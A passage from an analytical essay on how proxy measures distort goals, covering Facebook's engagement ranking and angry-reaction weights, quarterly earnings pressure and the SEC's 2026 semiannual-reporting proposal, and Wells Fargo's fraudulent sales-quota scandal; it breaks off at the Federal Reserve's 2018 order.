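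These are the parties' own estimates, and a party that has become more hostile has good reason to blame an algorithm. But the parties were admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, and the complaints came from several countries. Outside figures are harder to interpret. An analytics firm found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about social and political debate rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

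This evidence fits well with Campbell's concern that a measure could corrupt the work it monitors. The feed picked out divisive posts that people would have written anyway, and it also gave publishers and parties a reason to write more of them.

### Attempts to correct the measure

In 2017, before the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric existed, Facebook decided to count an emoji reaction as five likes, and an employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four likes in 2018, and that in 2019 its data scientists found angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. In April 2019, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number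 of angry reactions.

That July, staff proposed counting several reactions, including "angry", as a single like or as nothing. Facebook cancelled the worldwide launch at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by declining to treat one emotion differently from another. There was a good case for caution, as some staff had pointed out that anger can be essential to a protest against a corrupt government. The proposal came back later that year, along with a suggestion to remove the angry button, and failed again.

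Also in 2019, a data scientist found a flaw in Facebook's main defence against harmful posts, which was to cut their scores, typically in half. Scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion, and a post cut to half a billion would still go to the top of the feed.

Other employees worked on reshares, and in April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. They then turned to the downstream term. In early tests, reducing it for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

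In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took nine proposals to Zuckerberg. Researchers had revised them for months and estimated how each would affect free speech, Facebook's public image and MSI. One would have extended the downstream change beyond civic and health posts, and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making it. Early tests suggested that this kind of limit could cut coronavirus misinformation by up to 38%. Stepanov told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to more testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

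Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for people's wellbeing. Two years later, staff who wanted to improve what people saw had to show that their changes would not lower MSI.

Limiting the fix to civic and health posts also made it depend on software to recognise them. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal notice written after the fix, staff acknowledged that the civic classifier missed a lot in many countries at risk of violence. They planned a month's test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% of users split among three changes and 1% as a control group. The first change slowed posts that were spreading quickly through chains of reshares, the second demoted posts at least two reshares from the original, and the third removed the downstream term for every kind of post. None of these changes depends on what a post says, so they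 can work where classifiers are weak, and staff thought them easier to defend. Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee commented that this had reduced inflammatory content. Staff still planned to track MSI and the number of visits during the test.

Facebook stopped giving weight to the angry reaction in 2020, after further research showed that people consistently disliked receiving it on their own posts. It first cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, then in September reduced "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. In July, staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable". Also around September, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Afterwards, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation,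 disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity did not change.

The Cato Institute objects that "love" had far more influence on rankings, because people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The weekly totals support this, with about 63 billion clicks on "like", 11 billion on "love" and 429 million on "angry". At five points a reaction, "angry" would supply less than 2% of the points from all three, which may be why Facebook lost no activity when it stopped counting "angry" reactions. But those reactions still mattered, because they clustered on the posts that Facebook was trying to hold back. Facebook could probably have had the same benefit 14 months earlier if it had made the change then.

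### From politics to silence and back

Facebook made bolder corrections after rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It immediately capped the weight on live video at 60 times its base level, down from as much as 600 times. In August it announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Staff went further and removed those predictions from the ranking of such posts entirely, according to a later Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*.

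In late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board went further, choosing the most drastic of a range of options, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Advertisers and investors had pressed the company for years over its role in politics, and its leaders were tired of accusations of bias and censorship. This time Facebook accepted that people would use it somewhat less. After the change, established news publishers lost more views than outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell. Most users wanted at least as much civic content as before and objected mainly to the divisiveness and misinformation in it.

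The amount of political content was another proxy. It was easy to reduce but was a poor measure of hostility, and cutting it removed sound reporting along with hostile posts. Facebook later dropped the most aggressive version of these cuts, according to the extract on Election Law Blog. Social Media Today reports that politics then made up less than 3% of views in the feed, down from 6% around the 2020 election, and that Facebook had begun to rank sensitive topics more by what users said they valued.

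### Disputes over the documents

Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing the wider downstream change in 2020 are partly a matter of inference. Stepanov's memo gives the effect on MSI as the reason. In her Senate testimony, transcribed in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021), Haugen suggested that staff bonuses depended on MSI, but stressed that this was "just our interpretation", meaning hers and the reporter Jeff Horwitz's. Some of her other statements go beyond the files. She said that Zuckerberg would reject the change if it had any effect on MSI, whereas Stepanov wrote of a "material" one. She also said that Facebook did nothing about BuzzFeed's complaint, although Facebook's data scientists took it up in a memo. Her estimate that the civic and health fix missed 80 to 90% of sensitive posts is consistent with the staff's worries about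 coverage, but the figure does not appear in the *Big Levers* notice.

In UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Haugen called the spread of divisive content a side-effect of other choices and did not accuse Facebook of wanting to make people angry. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, similarly told the Journal that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together but had become too complex to foresee how the change might backfire.

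Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied for the company in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He accused the newspaper of picking quotations from leaked material to suggest that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, and argued that the drawbacks of some proposals outweigh their benefits. The record is incomplete. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin call it "fragmented" in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, and they withheld two of the five notes in a series on MSI because they contained sensitive information. The files also contain more about what researchers proposed than about how executives decided. According to an internal Facebook document on political influence, public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the algorithms, so MSI was probably not the only consideration. Still, the angry reaction is a poor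 example of a difficult trade-off, since Facebook's own analysts found no loss of activity.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, also denies that it is the source of political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another representative said, in a statement in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, that polarisation was falling in some countries where Facebook use had risen. The documents cannot disprove this, and according to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, experiments around the 2020 election do not suggest that Meta's algorithms are built to split people. The internal tests support the narrower conclusion that particular weights spread more misinformation and that Facebook could reduce it by changing them.

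### Meta's ranking goals since 2022

Facebook took three years to reduce the weight on angry reactions to zero, but it acted much faster when its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric threatened growth. In April 2018, it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it was combining MSI with more recommended video in 11 countries. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased visits and that better ranking of public content would do more.

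Competition from the video app TikTok pushed Facebook further in that direction. In July 2022 it filled its Home tab mostly with recommended content and put friends' posts in a separate Feeds tab (Fortune, 2022). Zuckerberg has since tried to recover some of Facebook's original purpose. In 2025 he named a return to "OG Facebook" as one of the year's main goals, and Fortune describes a revamped Friends tab that shows only friends' updates.

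Zuckerberg also testified in the US government's antitrust case against Meta. *Meta doesn't 'optimize directly' for time spent on its platform* quotes him as saying that he doesn't want a team to adopt a version of the algorithm merely because people stay 20 seconds longer. SocialPilot's *Facebook Algorithm Explained*, a marketing guide, reports that Meta has added user survey answers to its ranking of Reels, its short videos. But in describing its progress in early 2026, Meta credited improved ranking on Facebook with a 7% rise in views of unpaid posts and reported double-digit annual growth in the time Americans spent watching video there, according to Social Media Today. In January 2018 it had cited a fall in time spent as evidence that the feed was improving.

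## Quarterly earnings and long-term investment

Managers at YouTube and Facebook chose their own measures and could replace them. A company listed on a US stock exchange has much less freedom to replace quarterly earnings, the profit it makes in three months. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, has required companies to report every quarter since 1970, and investors judge them by their earnings. Most shareholders want a company to become more valuable over many years. Nobody can observe that directly, so investors use earnings as a proxy.

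The usual fear is that managers will raise this quarter's earnings by cutting spending that pays off later, such as research, repairs and training. Economists call this short-termism and have argued for decades about how common it is. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, and listed less short-termism as one possible benefit.

### How one figure governs a company

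Analysts at banks and brokers forecast each company's earnings per share, and the average forecast, the consensus, becomes a target. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked about 400 executives, mostly chief financial officers, which benchmarks mattered to them. The top two were the consensus and the company's earnings in the same quarter a year earlier.

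Missing analysts' consensus earnings forecast by a cent or two per share can cause a steep fall in the share price. Investors assume that a sound company can always raise earnings by a few cents, perhaps by delaying an advertising campaign, so they suspect that a company that misses has nothing left to cut. One executive compared a miss to seeing one cockroach and assuming there are hundreds more behind the walls. About 81% of executives said they tried to avoid a miss because it creates uncertainty about the company's prospects. This concern was more common at companies that give investors a lot of earnings guidance (87%) than at those that give little (70%).

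Executives also have a personal stake, because companies often pay them partly in shares. In the survey, they rated the share price and their own reputations above bonuses as reasons to meet a benchmark. Other published figures, such as the sales counts the bank Wells Fargo reported to investors, can become targets.

### Stein's model

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers may sacrifice good investments to inflate current earnings even when investors expect this and correct for it. The economist Michael Jensen had argued in 1986 that if investors can see through inflated earnings, managers who care about the share price won't sacrifice good investments, because doing so would only lower it.

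The model makes four assumptions:

1. Earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up or down over the years, and a passing part, such as the effect of a mild winter. Nobody can see the two separately. For each extra dollar of earnings this year, investors raise their forecast for every later year by *a* dollars, where *a* is between 0 and 1.
2. Managers can secretly add *b* dollars to this year's earnings by giving up *c(b)* dollars next year, for example by neglecting clients. The first dollar costs 1 + *r* next year, where *r* is the return that investors require, and each further dollar costs more.
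3. The share price equals the present value of the earnings that investors expect. An extra dollar of earnings this year therefore adds *a/r* dollars to the company's market value.
4. Managers sell a fraction *s* of their shares at this year's price and keep the rest. Pay linked to the share price, or the risk of a takeover, would have a similar effect.

Managers stop borrowing from next year when one more dollar would cost them as much as they gain from it. If *c′(b)* is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year, this happens when

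*c′(b)* = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *s*) × (1 + *s* × *a/r*).

If managers sell no shares, *s* is 0 and the last dollar costs 1 + *r*, so they sacrifice no investment that earns more than *r*. If *r* is 10%, *a* is 0.5 and managers sell just 2% of their shares each year, the last dollar costs about 1.23, so they give up investments that would have earned 20%.

Investors can work this out. Suppose they expect a company's managers to borrow $2 million every year, at a cost of $2.33 million the year after. The company then reports $0.33 million a year less than it would if the managers had never started borrowing. Investors allow for this when they value the shares, but shareholders still bear the loss.

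A manager who stopped would report $2 million less than investors expected. Investors couldn't tell this from a genuine fall in earnings, so they would cut the company's market value by $2 million × 0.5/0.1, or $10 million. Avoiding next year's cost is worth only about $0.12 million more than the $2 million given up, so managers about to sell 2% of their shares would lose more from the lower price than they would gain from the saving.

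Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. It would be better if managers didn't borrow from future earnings and investors didn't expect them to. But if investors trusted managers not to, a manager could profit by inflating current earnings.

Because the inflation of earnings is predictable, they remain as good a guide to a company's value as before. The inflation harms the business rather than the measure, so this case is closer to Campbell's law than to Goodhart's.

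The result depends on investors being unable to see the borrowing. They can see a new factory, so managers have little reason to cancel one. Investors find it harder to see that a company has neglected its clients or set its prices too high to win customers who would have stayed for years. Stein therefore warns that ordinary accounting data may never reveal the most important kinds of short-termism.

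Stein's example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that began funding small technology companies in 1980. It at first recorded these stakes at cost, so the small companies' losses did not reduce its reported profit. In 1985, a change in accounting standards forced it to include their expenses, which averaged 18% of profits over the next three years. Its new investments in them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. Its spending on in-house research kept growing, so it had not cut back on research in general, but this is only one company, and it may have run out of good ventures.

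### What executives said they would do

Graham and colleagues asked what a company might do, within accounting rules, if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. Among executives of public companies, 79.9% said it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said it might delay a new project even at a small cost in value. In answer to another question, 78% were willing to give up some value for smoother earnings.

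Only 7.9% said their company might change its accounting assumptions, for example about pensions. One executive explained that auditors can challenge a company's accounts but not its ordinary business decisions. The survey took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the stricter rules that followed may have led managers to change business decisions instead of the accounts. Executives may also be more willing to admit to changing business decisions.

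Executives were also asked about a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%. Even when the project would leave earnings exactly at the consensus forecast, they put the chance of going ahead at only 80% on average. In a January 2005 draft, Graham and colleagues reported that most managers would not start a worthwhile project if it meant missing the consensus.

These answers describe what executives believe their companies might do, and only 10.4% of the people approached replied. Some of the spending they would cut may be wasteful, and the answers don't show how much value companies lose. Graham and colleagues suggest that the true figures may be higher, since few people like to admit to damaging their own company. Many executives defended such cuts as the lesser evil, given how badly investors react when a company misses its earnings target, which puts them in the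 same position as the managers in Stein's model.

The survey's results for private companies are the hardest to reconcile with the usual account, because these companies have no public share price to protect. Their executives were slightly more likely than those at public companies to say they might cut discretionary spending (86.4%) or delay a project (59.1%). Only 46 of the responses came from private companies, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that they feel less pressure. Some of this pressure may come from banks, because private companies care a lot about meeting their loan conditions.

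### The case that markets reward patience

Jensen's best evidence was the high share prices of young companies, such as the biotechnology firm Genentech, that invested heavily while making losses. He also cited a study in which share prices outside the oil industry tended to rise when companies announced more investment. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that investors do not have to wait for a project to pay off. They can sell their shares as soon as other people recognise the project's worth, so even those who hold shares very briefly gain from a company's long-term investment. The paper then discusses ways in which this can fail.

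Stein answers each of Jensen's points. If managers accept only projects that will earn at least 23%, announcing one is very good news, and the share price will rise even though they have rejected many projects that would have earned 15% or 20%. A start-up's current earnings reveal little about its future, so *a* is small. An investor told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. If *a* is 0.1 instead of 0.5 in the example above, managers require a return of only about 14%.

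The executive survey complicates both sides of this argument. Executives at technology companies were more likely than others to say they might delay a project (71.8% against 52.8%). Executives at companies with a high share price relative to earnings were also more likely to say this (57.3% against 44.6%), although that difference is less certain. A high valuation evidently doesn't free managers from pressure to meet the quarterly target, perhaps because the share price could fall further when investors value a company far above its present profits.

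Jensen also thought managers complained about the stock market for selfish reasons, because it stopped them spending shareholders' money on projects they happened to like. Stein accepts that market pressure can stop such spending. But investors don't see everything managers see, so there is no reason to expect the pressure to eliminate only bad projects.

### Does frequent reporting reduce investment?

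If quarterly targets cause short-termism, investment should fall when companies start to report more often. Researchers can test this using changes in reporting rules. The SEC introduced quarterly sales reports for some companies in 1946, dropped them in 1953, required half-yearly reports from 1955 and moved to full quarterly reports in 1970. Other countries changed their rules later. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), which sets out its new proposal, summarises the research on these changes.

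| Place | Change in reporting | What researchers found | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–1970 | From yearly to half-yearly to quarterly | A large fall in investment | Markets and technology have changed greatly since |
| European Union | From half-yearly to quarterly | More overproduction and more cuts in discretionary spending | Rules and markets differ from those in the US |
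| United Kingdom, from 2007 | Quarterly statements became compulsory | No statistically significant effect on investment | Many statements gave no sales or earnings figures |
| Singapore | Quarterly reports compulsory above a threshold | No sign of short-termism, but lower value at smaller firms | The result applies to firms near the threshold |

Arthur Kraft and colleagues, who reported the US result, concluded that short-termism was the most likely explanation. A separate study found less innovation at companies that reported more often. But investment could also have fallen because investors were watching more closely and managers dropped bad projects. In a theoretical model by Frank Gigler and colleagues, frequent reporting has both effects. Research on the same period also found that more frequent reports made it cheaper for companies to raise money from shareholders, which should have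 encouraged investment, so something else must have outweighed this effect.

The UK stopped requiring quarterly statements in 2014, but its experience is a weak test of what would happen if American companies stopped publishing quarterly profits. The British statements only had to describe important events and the company's general position, so they did not have to include a profit figure for analysts to forecast. Opponents of the SEC's proposal often cite the UK evidence. AFREF, a group that campaigns for financial reform, quotes a study's conclusion that the move to half-yearly reporting "is not an effective remedy" for short-termism.

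The British experience does show that information can disappear. The number of analysts following companies there rose after 2007, and fell after 2014 at companies that stopped publishing quarterly reports altogether. The US history is better evidence about the effect of requiring companies to report profits, but it concerns the introduction of quarterly reports. Analysts and lenders have since built their work around these reports, so abolishing the requirement may not reverse the effects of introducing it.

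### The SEC's 2026 proposal

In September 2025 the Long-Term Stock Exchange petitioned the SEC to make quarterly reports optional. President Trump had called for the change in his first term and did so again that autumn, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes in *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026). The SEC published its proposal, file S7-2026-15, on 5 May 2026. It would let companies file one half-yearly report each year, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. They would still file an annual report.

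The SEC estimates that three quarterly reports cost the average company $330,000 a year and that one half-yearly report would cost $132,000, a saving of $198,000. It hopes that lower costs would persuade more companies to go public or stay public, and that managers would have more time for strategy and new products. MFA (2026), a trade association for investment funds, gives the SEC's totals as about $394 million in benefits and $159 million in costs a year.

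Short-termism plays a smaller part in the SEC's case. The SEC calls the research mixed and thinks that reporting less often is unlikely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. Executive pay and companies' own earnings guidance, it adds, may matter more. It also recognises that a company choosing its own schedule may ignore costs to others. For example, rival companies and their investors learn from the company's results, but the company has no reason to count that benefit.

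Support for the proposal came mainly from companies and from groups that promote long-term investment. In a 2019 survey by the Nasdaq stock exchange, 75% of 183 listed companies favoured half-yearly reports. FCLTGlobal, a non-profit whose members include companies and investors, called the proposal a "meaningful step" against short-termism.

Most of the large investor groups objected to the SEC's proposal. The Council of Institutional Investors, in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), called quarterly reports a "reality check" on share prices and doubted that they deter many companies from going public. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that groups representing financial advisers and analysts warned of wider gaps between well-informed investors and everyone else. As a compromise, the Investment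 Company Institute (2026), which represents investment funds, proposed keeping quarterly accounts but removing other parts of the form. SIFMA AMG (2026), an asset managers' group, also preferred to change the reports' contents rather than their frequency.

When the SEC asked about semi-annual reporting in 2018, it received 89 letters, according to *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting 2018 Comment Letter Tracker (S7-26-18)* (2026). This time it received more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), published by the campaign Keep It Quarterly. The campaign attributes the percentage to a tracker at Ohio State University. The SEC has confirmed only that it received a large number of comments. The campaign tells visitors that commenting takes two minutes, so the total partly reflects how well opponents organised.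 The campaign says the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, attributed the letters to "a misunderstanding".

On 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported four professors' view that the SEC had overstated the benefits of semi-annual reporting and understated the harms. One of the four, Richard Lambert, co-wrote research, cited by the SEC, on how better disclosure makes it cheaper for companies to raise money. In early December the rule was still a proposal, and companies still had to report every quarter.

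### Pressure and information

With half-yearly reports, a manager would gain nothing by moving profit from the second quarter into the first, because investors would see only the total, but moving profit from July into June would still work. Each report would also contain less random noise than a quarterly one, which would give investors reason to attach more weight to it (a higher *a* in Stein's terms). That would increase the reward for inflating reported profit.

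Many companies might also keep publishing quarterly profits. The SEC expects some to file half-yearly reports but still issue quarterly earnings announcements, because investors want them. Lenders often require quarterly or even monthly figures. When Austria relaxed its rules, only a few companies stopped reporting quarterly, but most left out the notes that explain the accounts. If American companies did the same, analysts would still have a number to forecast and managers a target to meet, but investors would lose the detailed accounts behind the number and the outside accountant's review that Form 10-Q requires.

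A company that stopped publishing quarterly figures altogether would escape more of the pressure, but its investors would lose more information. They couldn't tell six months of steady sales from one good holiday season, and they would take longer to notice a failing strategy and challenge the managers responsible for it. Quarterly reports encourage short-termism, but they are also one of the main ways outsiders discover that a company needs correction.

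The right choice probably differs between companies, as the SEC argues. Bar-Hava (2026), in *The SEC wants companies to report less. Who will demand better accounting?*, asks which of them would choose to report less. A saving of $198,000 matters most to small companies, but few analysts follow them, so their investors depend most on official reports. A biotechnology firm with no products to sell could report half-yearly with little loss, since its investors mainly watch its clinical trials. For the same reason, it probably already feels little pressure from quarterly earnings.

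As drafted, the proposal therefore seems likely to reduce the information investors receive more than it reduces the pressure on managers. Under Stein's formula, a more direct way to reduce that pressure is to lower *s*, the share of their stock that managers sell at the current price. A company could do this by making executives wait longer before they can sell the shares they receive as pay. Jensen wanted managers to own more stock, but in Stein's model ownership helps only if they hold on to it. In a survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, 85% of respondents said that managers' incentives and pay were significantly more important to long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting frequency. Boards can change pay without waiting for the SEC, but they can't bring *s* down to zero, because a takeover can force managers to sell at the current price.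 Making takeovers harder would reduce that risk, but it would also protect managers who deserve to lose their jobs.

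## Wells Fargo's sales quotas

Every quarter, the American bank Wells Fargo told investors its earnings and the average number of its products, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, that each customer household held. The bank's managers built sales quotas around this average, and thousands of staff met the quotas by opening accounts that customers had not asked for or did not need. People set the quotas, passed them down and found ways to meet them, with no algorithm involved.

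### From a figure for investors to a quota for each banker

Richard Kovacevich championed cross-selling, the sale of more products to existing customers, at the bank Norwest, and brought it to Wells Fargo when the two merged in 1998. The stated goal was to meet customers' financial needs. Someone who keeps a mortgage, savings and a credit card at one bank probably finds this useful, so products per household was a reasonable proxy for that goal. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020), by 2014 Wells Fargo was telling investors that it counted products "used" by customers, although managers knew that many went unused.

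The figure affected the pay of some executives, including Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the bank's retail division, the Community Bank, from 2007 to 2016. In October 2012 the division's risk officer asked a colleague why Tolstedt was preparing a sales plan that they knew was unattainable. The colleague replied that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". The exchange appears in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it settled with the government in 2020.

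Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm, describes how the quotas worked. Tolstedt and her head of finance set annual plans that colleagues called "50/50 plans", because the division's leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Each region divided its target among branches and bankers. Staff could check their progress on a daily scorecard. Frequent reports ranked the districts, and some managers phoned their branches several times a day.

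The bonuses were modest. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Over 60 working days, the second banker would make 240 more sales and earn $550 more, or about $2.30 per extra sale. Staff who broke the rules mostly blamed pressure from managers and fear of losing their jobs.

Worthless sales also raised later targets, because each year's plan started from the previous year's total. Suppose a branch's customers want a steady 1,000 new products a year, and the sales target starts at that level and grows by 8% annually. In the fourth year the branch must sell about 1,260 products, about a fifth of which nobody wants.

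### How staff met the quotas

Wells Fargo began to supplement its sales counts by tracking the share of new accounts that customers put money into and surveying customers about service. It eventually tied some bonuses to both, but staff found a way around each addition. This is the "proxy treadmill" that Braganza describes.

| What the bank counted | What managers took it to show | How some staff raised it |
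|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened | Customers had found something they needed | Forged signatures, or opened accounts for relatives |
| New accounts with money in them | Customers wanted the account | Moved in money from the customer's other account, or their own |
| Survey scores | Customers were happy | Entered false phone numbers so that nobody could reach unhappy customers |
| Bill-payment accounts in use | Customers used the service | Asked customers to make a token payment |

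One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. A measure of the share of accounts that were funded was introduced to discourage bad accounts, but it became an allowance for them. In Arizona, the regional head told a district manager to keep the share above the required 87.5%, but warned of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100%.

Consultants identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that staff might have opened without permission and funded by moving money between accounts. The total includes every account that fitted this pattern, not only proven cases. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) adds 565,000 credit cards. The bank admitted to millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products from 2002 to 2016. It dismissed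 about 5,300 people between January 2011 and March 2016, and referred more than 23,000 for investigation between 2011 and 2016.

All this hardly changed products per household, the figure reported to investors. When the directors' consultants removed every unfunded account, and every account or card that might have been unauthorised, the figure fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter, from about 6.2. The bank generally closed empty accounts within 90 days, which removed them from the figure, but the banker had already received credit for the sale. The Department of Justice nevertheless called the inflation "substantial". Its statement also covers products that customers had agreed to but seldom or never used, many of which the consultants would have left in. Whichever assessment is right, the quotas were a poor guide even to products per household, because they rewarded opening accounts rather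 than keeping them.

### Why a strong incentive can be worse than none

Economists had modelled this problem long before the scandal. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, large rewards for a measured task draw effort away from the others. The best contract may then have weak incentives or none, even if the employer's measure of that task is perfect.

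Suppose a banker divides the day between selling and advising customers on what they need. The bank can count sales but can't observe the quality of the advice. On a flat salary, the banker is willing to work eight hours and follows the bank's request to spend four on each task. With a bonus for sales, the banker is willing to work ten hours, but each hour spent advising now means a smaller bonus, so the banker spends all ten selling.

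Suppose a day's work is worth $10 × hours selling × hours advising to the bank. The hours are multiplied on the assumption that each task is useless without the other, since selling without advice produces accounts that nobody uses. Under the flat salary, an employee spends 4 hours on each task, so the day is worth 4 × 4 × $10, or $160. Under the bonus, the employee sells for 10 hours and advises for none, so the day is worth nothing to the bank, which must still pay the bonus.

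The result depends on how much the unmeasured task matters. If each hour of either task were worth $20 whatever the banker did with the rest of the day, the flat salary would yield $160 and the bonus $200, so any bonus costing less than $40 would pay for itself. An employer can also try to measure the neglected task, or give the two tasks to different people. Wells Fargo tried to measure the neglected task, but staff falsified the new measures too.

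Holmström and Milgrom were writing about honest effort rather than forgery, but forging a signature is also a way to spend time on the measured task. The threat of dismissal works much as a bonus does, so the incentive to sell at Wells Fargo was far stronger than $2.30 a sale. Tolstedt understood the principle. In a 2004 email to John Stumpf, who became chief executive in 2007, she wrote that a bank that rewarded staff for "sales per day alone" was "asking for trouble".

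### Warnings from 2002 onwards

In 2002 the bank found that almost everyone at a Colorado branch had been cheating in a sales promotion, and set up a task force. Two years later an internal investigator reported that cases of "gaming", the bank's term for manipulating sales, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. Staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared dismissal if they missed them. The investigator recommended reducing or dropping the goals, and noted that two other banks had far fewer such dismissals after changing their incentive schemes. The chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer received the report, but a memo to Tolstedt that December left out its contents.

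Later warnings did reach Tolstedt. By 2012 regional heads were complaining regularly that the quotas were too high and produced what some called "junk" accounts. The division's leaders took these complaints as haggling for easier targets, and blamed the cheating on dishonest staff and poor local managers. They trained people and dismissed the offenders they caught, but made only small cuts to the quotas.

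The staff responsible for checking the Community Bank had little power over it. Wells Fargo told its managers to run their businesses "like you own it", and the division's own risk and personnel chiefs reported to Tolstedt. Michael Loughlin, the company's chief risk officer, suspected in 2012 that the quotas led to poor-quality sales, but he could only try to persuade. Tolstedt told Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, to stop discussing the problem with Loughlin. Lawyers saw many of the cases but focused on the cost of lawsuits by dismissed staff, which was small.

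Managers also misread the dismissals. In late 2013 Stumpf learned that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff a year for sales violations, and concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the 1% included only people caught in a single year, so the share of staff who had cheated was bound to be higher. The internal auditors made a similar mistake. In December 2013 they rated the division's controls "Effective" because it was finding violations and dismissing those responsible, a standard by which more dismissals could make the controls look better. They did not ask why there were so many violations.

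The board heard little of this. Before a meeting in May 2015, its risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals. Investigators had counted 1,229 departures over sales practices in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. But managers deleted the overall percentage from the presentation and told directors of 230 dismissals from one investigation. The directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the settlements of September 2016.

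The directors were also judging a scandal that happened while they oversaw the bank. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the directors had largely ignored their own central role. They did admit to three failings, including that they should have pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal in 2015. The emails and case records they cite are stronger evidence than their account of what they knew. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed.

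Ignorance is only part of the explanation, because the quotas also made money, and they harmed customers long before the damage to shareholders was visible. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, alleged that the pressure produced more genuine sales than the bank could otherwise have made, and that the bank tolerated misconduct as an acceptable side effect. The directors' evidence supports this. Tolstedt's head of finance reportedly thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one, and the division's leaders worried that stricter rules would reduce good sales.

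Pressure for a thorough correction came from outside the bank. The Los Angeles Times published articles about its sales practices in late 2013, and the Los Angeles City Attorney sued in May 2015. In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal regulators. Five days after the settlement was announced, the bank said it would abolish the quotas, and it did so on 1 October. Its new pay plan for branch staff made fixed salary a larger share of pay and based bonuses on customer service, broadly in line with Holmström and Milgrom's model.

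### A cap on growth

The directors took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior managers. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. That included $500 million for investors whom the bank had misled about cross-selling. The SEC (2023) announced that Tolstedt had agreed to pay a $3 million penalty over similar charges.

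The most unusual penalty came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises large banking companies. On 2 February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which was about $1.95 trillion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans as long as its average assets over two consecutive quarters stayed under the limit. It also agreed to replace four directors.

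The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set out what the bank had to do before it could grow again:

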